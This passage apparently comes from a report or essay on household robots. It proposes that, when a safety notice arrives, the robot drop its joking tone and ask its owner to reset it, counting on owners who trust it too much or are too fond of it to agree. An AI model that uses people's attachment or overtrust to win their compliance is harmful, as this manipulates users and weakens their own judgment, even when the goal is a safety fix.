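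The same paper cites a study in which people complied more when the robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task. A maker could use this to encourage the reset. When the safety notice arrives, the robot could stop joking, say that its grip is faulty and ask its owner to reset it that evening. An owner who trusts her robot too much, or is too fond of it, might agree to the reset when the robot asks, even if she would put it off when the company asks. This would work only if the maker's message reached the robot and the robot repeated it accurately, and it still needs to be tested with people who have owned their robots for a long time.
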